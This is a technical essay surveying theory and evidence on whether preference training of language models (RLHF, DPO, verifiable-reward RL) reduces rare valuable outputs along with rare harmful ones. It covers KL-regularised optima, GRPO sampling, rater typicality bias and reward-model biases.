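# Does preference training suppress rare valuable outputs along with rare harmful ones?

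## The question, and the training it concerns

Developers of most language-model assistants use preference training to make the model more helpful and its harmful answers rarer. People, or another AI model standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and developers adjust the model so that answers like the preferred one become more probable. The training also tends to make a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, which researchers call mode collapse or diversity collapse. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite several experiments in which reinforcement learning made a model's samples less diverse. They add that average performance seems to improve, while the effect on worst-case behaviour is unclear.

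Some of the outputs a model produces only once in a thousand or once in a million attempts do serious harm (the harmful tail). Others are unusually good, such as a new hypothesis or a proof that takes an unexpected route (the valuable tail). Preference training could make both kinds rarer by pulling answers towards typical ones that people like. It could also remove the harmful outputs while leaving the good ones as frequent as before, or even making them common.

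### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the answer so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps, a factorisation that the RLHF Book's *Definitions* appendix sets out:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

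Every possible answer therefore has some probability, usually a tiny one, and these probabilities together make up the output distribution. The software produces an answer by sampling, which means drawing one token at a time at random according to the token probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Before computing the token probabilities, the software divides the model's raw token scores by a setting called the temperature. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a higher one flattens the distribution.

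### From base model to assistant

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes this model as a predictor that has learned one skill, guessing the next token. Given a question, it may produce an answer or just more questions like it. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

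The classic form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper and colleagues divide into three steps. Developers first sample answers and collect judgements on them. They then fit a reward model, a second network that scores answers to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

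Left alone, the reinforcement learning step would chase the score wherever it led. Developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model (typically the model as it stood before this step). With $a$ for the reference model, $q$ for the model in training and $r$ for the reward, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{a(y)}$$

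The KL term is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the term's weight relative to the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started.

Verifiable-reward training (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one or a program passes its tests. Current recipes combine these stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one that runs SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Its RLVR stage uses mathematics problems and instructions whose completion a program can verify. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a learned reward model for open-ended quality, which has no such check. Because a finished assistant has been through several kinds of training, comparing it with its base model cannot,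 on its own, show that preference training caused a loss of variety.

### Why training on checkable answers counts as evidence

Much of the best evidence on rare good outputs comes from RLVR, which involves no preferences. This evidence is relevant to preference training partly because the optimisation is nearly the same. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the dominant RLVR algorithm maximises the reward-minus-KL objective that work on RLHF popularised, although some developers now drop the KL penalty.

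The other reason is that correct answers can be counted. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct, called pass@k, is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Coverage is the share of problems for which a model gets at least one correct answer within a stated number of samples. Dymetman describes a recurring pattern in which RLVR raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large $k$, sometimes below the base model's. Part of his explanation is that when every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0, a model that always repeats one correct solution earns as much reward as a model that spreads its probability over a hundred different correct solutions. Only the KL penalty favours keeping the other ninety-nine.

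Evidence from RLVR can show the effects of the optimiser but not those of human judges, so it can't show whether raters mark down answers for being strange. An automatic check also gives a clumsy proof and a brilliant one the same mark, so "valuable" here means only "correct on a problem the model rarely solves".

### Three meanings of "suppress"

The weakest claim is that an output has become less likely per sample, so someone who asks once and sees one answer will get it less often. This per-sample probability matters most for harm, because a popular assistant answers an enormous number of single requests and each harmful answer can do damage on its own.

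A good answer has to turn up only once, provided somebody recognises it. People searching for one can use best-of-N, which means drawing $N$ answers and keeping the one that scores highest. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) points out that performance under this procedure depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution, not on the average answer. Training suppresses the valuable tail in the best-of-N sense if it makes the best of $N$ draws worse. A particular good answer can become rarer without this happening, since other answers just as good may have taken its place.

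An output can also fall out of reach, meaning that no practical number of samples would be likely to contain it. Suppose a base model finds a certain proof once in 1,000 draws on average. A thousand draws then have a 63% chance of including it. If training cuts the rate to one in 100,000, a thousand draws have only a 1% chance, but 100,000 draws would have a 63% chance again, and a well-funded search might draw that many. At one in a trillion, the proof would be out of reach. Dymetman notes that under the usual objective with a KL penalty, the ideal solution never reduces a probability to zero, so whether an output is out of reach always depends on how many samples one can afford to draw.

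Rare outputs are not necessarily valuable. Most of the improbable things a language model can write are junk, so raising the temperature is a poor way to restore variety. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that it adds more incoherence than novelty. Even a sensible minority answer may not be worth having. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". Always replying "probably" serves the user better than replying "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, though it is less varied. Because raw counts of variety can mislead, some researchers count variety only among answers that are good enough (quality-filtered diversity). *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites one such measurement, by Shypula and colleagues, in which preference-tuned models kept more diversity among their high-quality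 outputs.

### Two bell curves

Training can nearly eliminate harmful answers and raise average quality while making the best answers worse, as a toy example shows. Each answer has a quality score, and a score below −2 counts as harmful. Before training, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After training, they are still normally distributed, but the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

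The best of $N$ independent draws lies below a value $y$ only if all $N$ draws do. The probability of this is $F(y)^N$, where $F(y)$ is the chance that one draw lies below $y$. Grossmann (2022) uses this formula in *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* to compute that the best of 1,000 draws from the standard bell curve averages 3.2414. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the average is $\mu + 3.2414\sigma$. The last column of the table changes only the spread after training, to 0.9.

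| | Before | After, spread 0.5 | After, spread 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Below −2 | 2.3% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2,300 |
| Above 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 76 |
| Above 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2,300 |
| Expected best of 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.62 | 3.92 |

The narrow curve is better for someone who draws a single answer but worse for someone who draws a thousand and keeps the best. The two models' expected best answers are equal when the expected best of $N$ standard draws is $\mu/(1-\sigma)$, here 2, which takes about 27 samples. Answers scoring above 3 have become scarce, though a determined search can still find them, and answers above 4 are effectively gone.

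With a spread of 0.9, the result reverses. Excellent answers become more common, and the best of 1,000 scores higher. The level point, where the expected best scores before and after training are equal, moves out to 10, which would take something like $10^{23}$ samples to reach. Harm still falls about fiftyfold, but far less than with the narrow curve. So a higher average and fewer disasters don't show what happened to the best answers. That depends on how much the spread shrank or, since real scores may not follow a bell curve, on the shape of the upper tail. The toy model also puts harm and excellence at opposite ends of a single scale, so it can't represent a superbly competent answer to a dangerous request, which is both excellent and harmful.

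Something close to the narrow curve occurs in practice in image generators. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) drew 128 images per prompt from the image model SD3.5-M before and after several kinds of reinforcement learning. The prompts described scenes harder to compose than those in training, such as "two flamingos and five pink rabbits". For one trained version, the average score of a single image rose from 0.180 to 0.235, while the expected best of 128 fell from 0.685 to 0.666. The trained version's expected best score dropped below the original model's between 16 and 32 samples.

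Their analysis generalises the two bell curves to any shape. Let $\Delta Q(u)$ be the change in score at quantile $u$, so that $u = 0.5$ is the median image and $u$ near 1 the very best. The trained model's advantage in best-of-N is then

$$A_N = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

At $N = 1$ every quantile counts equally, but at $N = 128$ the top few per cent get nearly all the weight, so improving typical images hardly matters.

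The reversal did not appear in Wang and Ying's other two experiments. In rendering text inside images, the trained models' lead shrank with more samples but stayed positive. When Wang and Ying trained on one learned model of human preference and scored the results with another, the lead held roughly steady up to 128 samples. This last experiment most closely resembles preference training, and it showed no loss among the highest-scoring images. But a preference model assigned the scores, and it may not score strange, excellent images highly.

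### Where the question came from

Much of the discussion goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which a researcher writing as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published in November 2022. *Mysteries of mode collapse* compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which followed instructions. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 replied in almost the same way on every draw that there is no one answer, often giving individual tokens a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favoring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to text-davinci-002's replies. At 1.9 they stayed close to the stock reply until they broke down into word salad, so flattening the distribution did not recover sensible alternatives.

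The original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Within two weeks janus posted a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, saying that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Commenters found OpenAI's description of the actual method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. This method is hard to classify because the model learned by imitation, but labellers selected some of what it imitated. The samples came from a mix of earlier models, and one commenter wondered whether some of those had been trained with RLHF and passed on its effects, which nobody outside OpenAI could check.

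In March 2023 another post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. That model did not show the spike at 97. Across four prompts, the authors found no consistent ordering of base, fine-tuned and RLHF models by entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. They argued that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model close to its base, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. But they acknowledged that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed RLHF had damaged the model's calibration, and that models optimized too hard against a reward model lose entropy.

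The writer Gwern objected that entropy per token was the wrong measure. He pointed to an anecdote in janus's post about an OpenAI model, over-trained to sound positive, whose stories all ended in a wedding party. The wording leading up to that ending could still vary as much as before. Gwern had also spent a few hours generating Japanese waka verse, and text-davinci-003 had not given him one usable poem, while text-davinci-002 easily changed topic and form. This is one reader's impression, but it concerns whether the model still produced good poems, which the entropy plots could not show. His summary page *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that best-of-N sampling, which draws many answers and keeps the best, gains less once temperature stops producing different answers, though nobody in the exchange had measured this.

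## What theory predicts for rare outputs

The usual objective in preference training, reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution, so one can calculate an answer's probability after perfectly successful training from its original probability and its reward. In this calculation, rarity alone doesn't make an answer less likely. A rare answer becomes less likely if its reward understates its value, and there are plausible reasons why real rewards would.

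### The distribution that training aims for

As before, $a$ is the reference model, $q$ is the model in training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise, $J(q)$, is the average reward under $q$ minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a)$.

Now multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and divide by the total, so that the results sum to 1:

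$$q^*(y) = \frac{a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{q^*(y)}{a(y)} + \beta \log Z$. When this expression replaces $r(y)$ in $J$, the terms containing $a$ cancel, which leaves

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second lowers the total unless $q$ equals $q^*$, so $q^*$ is the unique optimum.

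*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as a Bayesian update in which the reference model is the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward. A rare answer has a low prior, so it needs strong evidence to become common. Without the penalty there is no prior, and the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer (or on several, if they tie). Korbak and colleagues note that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, calls the result preference collapse.

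The ratio between two answers is easier to work with than the probabilities themselves, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\log \frac{q^*(y_1)}{q^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{a(y_1)}{a(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases most of its analysis on this equation. If rewards are finite, the equation implies that any answer with nonzero probability under the reference model also has nonzero probability at the optimum. It also implies that the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards stays the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

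Verifiable-reward training normally gives every correct answer the same reward of 1. If a base model solves a problem 20% of the time, the optimal model under a weak penalty solves it almost always, and each correct solution, even the most unusual, becomes about five times as likely. The exact optimum therefore can't lower pass@k at any $k$. The drops that Dymetman describes must have another cause, such as a missing penalty or training that doesn't reach the optimum.

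The probability of one answer relative to another grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and differ by 0.1 in reward. At $\beta = 0.001$, a value they describe as common, the higher-reward answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

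An answer becomes more common exactly when $r(y) > \beta \log Z$. The right-hand side is a kind of average score for the reference model's answers, weighted towards the high scores. It is close to the plain average when the penalty is very strong and approaches the highest available score as the penalty weakens. The answer's own rarity barely affects whether it becomes more common. With a weak penalty, though, a good answer will become rarer if another answer scores slightly higher.

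### One brilliant answer, scored well or badly

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.94, a harmful one with probability 0.05 and a brilliant one with probability 0.01. The reward is 1 for the ordinary answer and −1 for the harmful one. The reward for the brilliant answer is 2 if the reward model scores its quality accurately, but only 0.5 if it scores the answer lower for being unusual.

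With $\beta = 0.5$ and a fair score, the three weights $a(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ are $0.94e^{2} \approx 6.95$, $0.05e^{-2} \approx 0.007$ and $0.01e^{4} \approx 0.55$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the second column of the table, and the other columns are calculated the same way.

| | Before | β = 0.5, scored 2 | β = 0.5, scored 0.5 | β = 0.1, scored 2 | β = 0.1, scored 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
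| Ordinary | 94% | 92.6% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 99.99% |
| Harmful | 5% | 0.09% | 0.10% | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 9 billion |
| Brilliant | 1% | 7.3% | 0.39% | 99.6% | 0.007% |

At $\beta = 0.5$, harm falls to about 0.1% whether the reward model scores the brilliant answer high or low. But the brilliant answer becomes seven times as common if its score is high, and loses more than half its probability if its score is low. A developer who tracked only the harmful answer and the average reward would see similar success in both cases. The brilliant answer stays at its original 1% if its score is about 0.97, nearly the same as the ordinary answer's.

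Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 gives the reward model's scores more weight. If the reward model underrates a brilliant answer, that answer now turns up about once in 14,000 draws, and the chance of seeing it in a thousand draws falls from 98% at $\beta = 0.5$ to 7%. If the reward model scores it fairly, it becomes the model's standard reply. The brilliant answer overtakes the ordinary one when the reward gap divided by $\beta$ exceeds the logarithm of the original ratio of the ordinary answer's probability to the brilliant one's. Here the gap is 1 and $\log 94 \approx 4.5$, so this happens once $\beta$ falls below about 0.22. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a small simulation with two high-reward regions. They predicted that the preferred region would change at $\beta \approx 0.13$, and it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

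So a weaker penalty hurts rare valuable outputs only where the reward scores them incorrectly. It helps remove harm in every column, so developers have a reason to weaken the penalty even if they don't know how the reward affects unusual work.

### A reward that favours familiar text

In the example, the low score for the brilliant answer was an assumption. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a mechanism that would produce such scores systematically. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may prefer typical answers even when they are no better. The log-probability of an answer under the base model serves as a measure of how typical it is, and the reward becomes

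$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log a(y)$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (Their version also has a noise term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.) Because $e^{\alpha \log a(y)/\beta}$ is the same as $a(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, putting this reward into the optimum gives

$$q^*(y) \propto a(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

With this bias, training raises the old probability ratio between two equally good answers to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ instead of preserving it. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, an answer that was 100 times rarer than an equally good one becomes 10,000 times rarer. Zhang and colleagues describe the bias as a tiebreaker, which matters most for tasks such as writing jokes, where many answers are about equally good.

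A rare answer that is better can still gain, but only if its advantage in true quality exceeds $\alpha$ times the logarithm of how much rarer it is. In the three-answer example, the brilliant answer is 94 times rarer than the ordinary one and one point better in true quality. A bias of $\alpha = 0.33$ lowers its score by 1.5 points relative to the ordinary answer, which is enough to turn the fairly scored case into the underrated one. With the same bias, an answer a million times rarer than the ordinary one would have to be 4.6 points better to get the same score.

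The harmful answer is rare too, so the same bias pushes it down further, from 0.1% to about 0.014% at $\beta = 0.5$. This is the clearest way, in theory, that training could suppress both valuable and harmful rare outputs. The bias penalizes outputs for being rare, and would do so even if raters otherwise judged harm and quality perfectly.

The size of the effect in practice is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues found a positive $\alpha$ in ratings of equally correct answers, but they measured typicality as average log-probability per token. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so their estimate can't go directly into the exponent. They also used the base model both to measure typicality and as the reference for the KL penalty. If developers instead penalise distance from a supervised fine-tuned model, the typicality and reference factors no longer combine into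 a single power, although the bias still favours typical text.

### Results that predict concentration

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that diversity collapse follows from the training objective, and would occur even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. They call a distribution multimodal if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and they show that common settings often prevent this. One such setting is a weak penalty with varied rewards, where small differences in reward produce large differences in probability. Another is equal rewards for answers with very different reference probabilities, because training then never raises the rare answer's probability relative to the common one's.

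With varied rewards and a weak penalty, a good answer that scores slightly lower can almost disappear. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the imbalance already in the reference model, so a correct proof that was a hundred times rarer than the textbook one stays a hundred times rarer, even though both become more likely. Training has then failed to promote the unusual proof, which is a fair complaint if the goal is discovery, but it hasn't suppressed it.

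GX-Chen and colleagues show that reversing the KL penalty, which some researchers have hoped would help, changes the family of optimal distributions but still leaves equally rewarded answers in the same ratio as under the reference model. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, a)$, mainly penalizes the model $q$ for producing what the reference model $a$ rarely produces, while $\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, q)$ mainly penalizes it for dropping what the reference model often produces. With either penalty, the optimum can be varied or concentrated, depending on $\beta$ and the rewards.

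A second line of argument starts from the raters. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, ask what happens when people disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. The standard reward model, named after Bradley and Terry, fits scores so that the gap between two answers equals the log-odds of the preference, $r(y) - r(y') = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Substituting this into the ratio equation gives

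$$\frac{q^*(y)}{q^*(y')} = \frac{a(y)}{a(y')} \left( \frac{p}{1-p} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is equivalent to Slocum and colleagues' Proposition 3.1, which also covers DPO because DPO has the same theoretical optimum. They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model finds both answers equally likely and raters split 80 to 20, the majority's answer appears 99.9999% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.01$, even a 51–49 split becomes roughly 98 to 2.

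They apply this to a hard geometry problem. Suppose 60% of the preferred answers use synthetic methods (classical arguments from points, lines and circles), 40% use coordinates, and only coordinates lead to the solution. If the model starts out equally likely to use either method, then at $\beta = 0.1$ it would try coordinates in about 1.7% of its answers, and a hundred answers would still probably include at least one attempt. At $\beta = 0.01$ the odds against coordinates are about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1, and no practical search would be likely to find one.

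Whether amplifying the majority preference is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. In the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that may be random error. Where it is, amplifying the majority improves the model, much as taking a vote would. It makes the model worse where the minority knows something the majority doesn't. If one rater in five can follow an unusual proof and the other four prefer the familiar one, training to the optimum discounts the expert's judgement as much as it would a careless mistake.

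Slocum and colleagues attribute the amplification to the KL penalty, although removing the penalty makes it worse. The penalty combines two terms under one coefficient, $\beta$. One term rewards the model for spreading its probability, and the other rewards it for producing text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Raising $\beta$ far enough to represent the minority would also keep the model very close to the reference model, so they propose giving each term its own coefficient.

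Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path of training instead of its end point, and they leave the penalty out. In their model, each possible outcome $i$ has an adjustable raw score, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. Training changes the scores smoothly in whatever direction raises the average reward $\bar r$ fastest. The ratio of two outcomes then changes according to

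$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j, \qquad A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

$A_i$ is the outcome's advantage over the average. Since each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's current probability, the more common of two equally good outcomes gets the larger update and becomes even more common.

A small example shows how much the training path can matter. Suppose a model starts with 50% wrong answers, 40% of one correct solution and 10% of another. At the optimum with a weak KL penalty, the rarer solution would double to 20%. But solving the equation of Sinha and colleagues for this case shows the rarer solution falling to about 3% by the time the model is right 99% of the time, and to near 1% at 99.9%. The decline never reverses, though it slows as accuracy rises because a correct answer has little advantage once nearly all answers are correct.

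Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a grid where two destinations gave the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. The policy reached both early in training but eventually went to the one with 35 paths nearly every time, despite a bonus for varied behaviour.

Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling this collapse inevitable. The probability factor in the update comes from following the ordinary gradient of the softmax scores. Under the natural gradient, another standard update rule, the log-ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate $r_i - r_j$, so equally good outcomes keep their ratio. Adding a KL penalty also changes the end point to $q^*$, as derived above. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes the collapse but say it needs careful tuning.

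### Why a KL penalty can prevent collapse and permit it

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them, and they want the first to keep producing varied errors. Using the same formula, they prove that if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum of the penalised objective, because the formula multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is always positive. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". Korbak and colleagues had likewise credited the KL penalty with preserving a language model's fluency and diversity.

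The proof and the algebra of GX-Chen and Slocum are all correct, but the papers define collapse differently. A distribution that gives one answer 99.9999% of the probability and another 0.0001% has full support, yet nearly everyone who samples from it will see only the first answer. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty shrinks.

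Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash* that full support does not depend on a KL penalty, because a softmax with finite scores gives every permitted text a positive probability. Many correct answers are still so improbable that they are "effectively invisible" to anyone drawing a limited number of samples. Wu and colleagues therefore count a problem as accessible only if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a stated threshold.

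The penalty does provide a more useful guarantee than a nonzero probability. Since $Z$ can't exceed $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward available,

$$q^*(y) \ge a(y)\, e^{-(r_{\max} - r(y))/\beta}$$

An answer that scores half a point below the top keeps at least 37% of its original probability at $\beta = 0.5$ and at least 1/148 of it at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.01$ the guaranteed minimum is about one part in $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is too small to matter in practice. The penalty therefore protects undervalued answers from collapse only when it is strong.

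The guarantee also applies to harmful answers. At $\beta = 0.5$, an answer whose reward is two points below the maximum keeps at least 1/55 of its original probability, even if training works perfectly. Because the same $\beta$ applies to everything the model writes, a developer can't use it to protect brilliant answers without also protecting some harmful ones. Protecting only the brilliant answers requires a reward that scores them higher than the harmful ones.

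### Outputs that training never samples

The optimum is calculated over every possible answer, but actual training uses a limited number of samples, which may not include a rare answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for verifiable-reward training, samples a group of $N$ answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, their rewards are equal and the prompt has no effect on that update.

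Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often such a group changes the model without containing a particular kind of rare correct answer. Let $\mu$ be the chance that one draw is correct, and $\tau$ the smaller chance that it is correct in the rare way. The probability is

$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that no draw is a rare solution. The other two subtract the cases where the draws are all common correct solutions or all wrong, because the model doesn't change in those cases. For a problem that the model solves half the time, with a rare solution that appears in 1% of draws, the result is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 0.6% for groups of 512. Groups of moderate size, which are widely used because large ones take more compute, are the most likely to reinforce the common solutions without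 the rare one. Very small groups often leave the model unchanged, and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

Because probabilities sum to 1, an update that makes the sampled correct answers more likely must take probability from other answers, which may include correct answers it hasn't sampled. Plyusov and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with a finite list of answers, that the unsampled correct answers can lose probability even as the total probability of correct answers rises. They also simulated a policy with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of correct answers rose at every group size (the number of answers sampled per update). At intermediate group sizes, however, the correct answers that became less likely had initially held most of that total. A group size of 131,072 preserved nearly all the correct answers.

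Plyusov and colleagues warn against treating the exact group sizes as predictions for language models. The simulation also gives each answer its own score, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers. Reinforcing one proof can therefore raise the probability of similar proofs that training never sampled, or lower the probability of dissimilar ones, and the formulas don't show how far these effects spread.

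DPO has a similar problem because an unusual answer that appears in none of its training pairs does not directly influence training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that the reward implied by a DPO-trained model is poorly calibrated for answers to which the reference model assigns very low probability, which include most of the rare valuable ones.

Training can miss rare harmful outputs in the same way. Suppose a harmful answer appears once in a million draws, and training samples 100,000 answers to prompts that could produce it. There is about a 90% chance that the harmful answer never appears in those samples, in which case no low reward directly reduces its probability. Its probability may still fall because training penalised similar answers, but a developer can't determine whether that happened from the optimum, which assumes that the reward reaches every output.

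## Whether raters and reward models mark down unusual work

The usual training objective makes a rare good answer rarer if its score understates its quality. Audits of the scores have found that people mildly prefer familiar text, and that general-purpose reward models can barely distinguish competent creative work from excellent work. Because unusual text is also worse on average, there is much less evidence that people or reward models mark it down for being unusual.

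### Typicality bias in human ratings

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed adding a typicality term to the reward, tested for this term in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and computed each answer's average log-probability per token under a base model. They then used the difference in this average to predict, by logistic regression, which answer people had rated more helpful. The coefficient, their estimate of $\alpha$, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, both with a standard error of about 0.07.

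According to this fit, an answer one standard deviation more typical than its partner wins about 59% of the time, or at odds of roughly 1.4 to 1. This preference is mild, but training can amplify it. If a reward model learned those odds exactly, training to the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would raise them to the tenth power, or about 33 to 1, in addition to the advantage the typical answer already had under the reference model.

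Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets, sampling 2,500 pairs from each. A base model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one 54% to 62% of the time. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so the comparison doesn't control for quality. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of them, UltraFeedback.

### Is familiar text simply better?

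Raters may prefer predictable text because it is better. Matching pairs on correctness rules out only part of this explanation, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability. The regression on matched pairs also has no term for length. Some of the 0.57 therefore probably reflects a reasonable preference for better answers, but we can't tell how much from the data.

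Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tried to build a cleaner comparison using pairs of stories by the same model that were similar in length and quality and differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't yield less predictable stories. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 did, as did selecting the less predictable of its ordinary stories, but with both methods some of the stories contradicted themselves. In one, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries.

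The two authors then read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which. Three of the less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, as did one of the more predictable stories, and the authors preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. Eight pairs are too few to support an estimate, and four of them were the most extreme available. Still, a rater who usually chose the more predictable story in these pairs would have had good reason to.

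Their main experiment tested whether post-training makes language models prefer predictable writing when they act as judges. A model from each training stage of two open model families compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the predictable story exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. The data are compatible with an increase of up to about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The judges were 7-billion-parameter models, and the stories came from ten prompts. Each pair compared stories from different training stages, so the effect of predictability was hard to separate from that of training stage.

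Among the best writing, the link between familiarity and quality is weaker. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that professionals write less predictably than models do. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), both expert and ordinary readers tended to prefer the passage that a language-model judge had scored as more novel, so people evidently don't dislike novelty in itself. The defence of familiar text therefore works fairly well for typical model output but poorly for excellent human writing. A proper control would need unusual texts that independent readers had already judged to be good, and Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest using human-written stories with human quality ratings.

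### How reward models amplify small preferences

A reward model learns from raters, but it can exaggerate their preferences or learn the wrong ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five features common in model-written text: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. There were 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair.

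The reward models and language-model judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Across the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with being chosen by a reward model and at −0.12 with being chosen by people.

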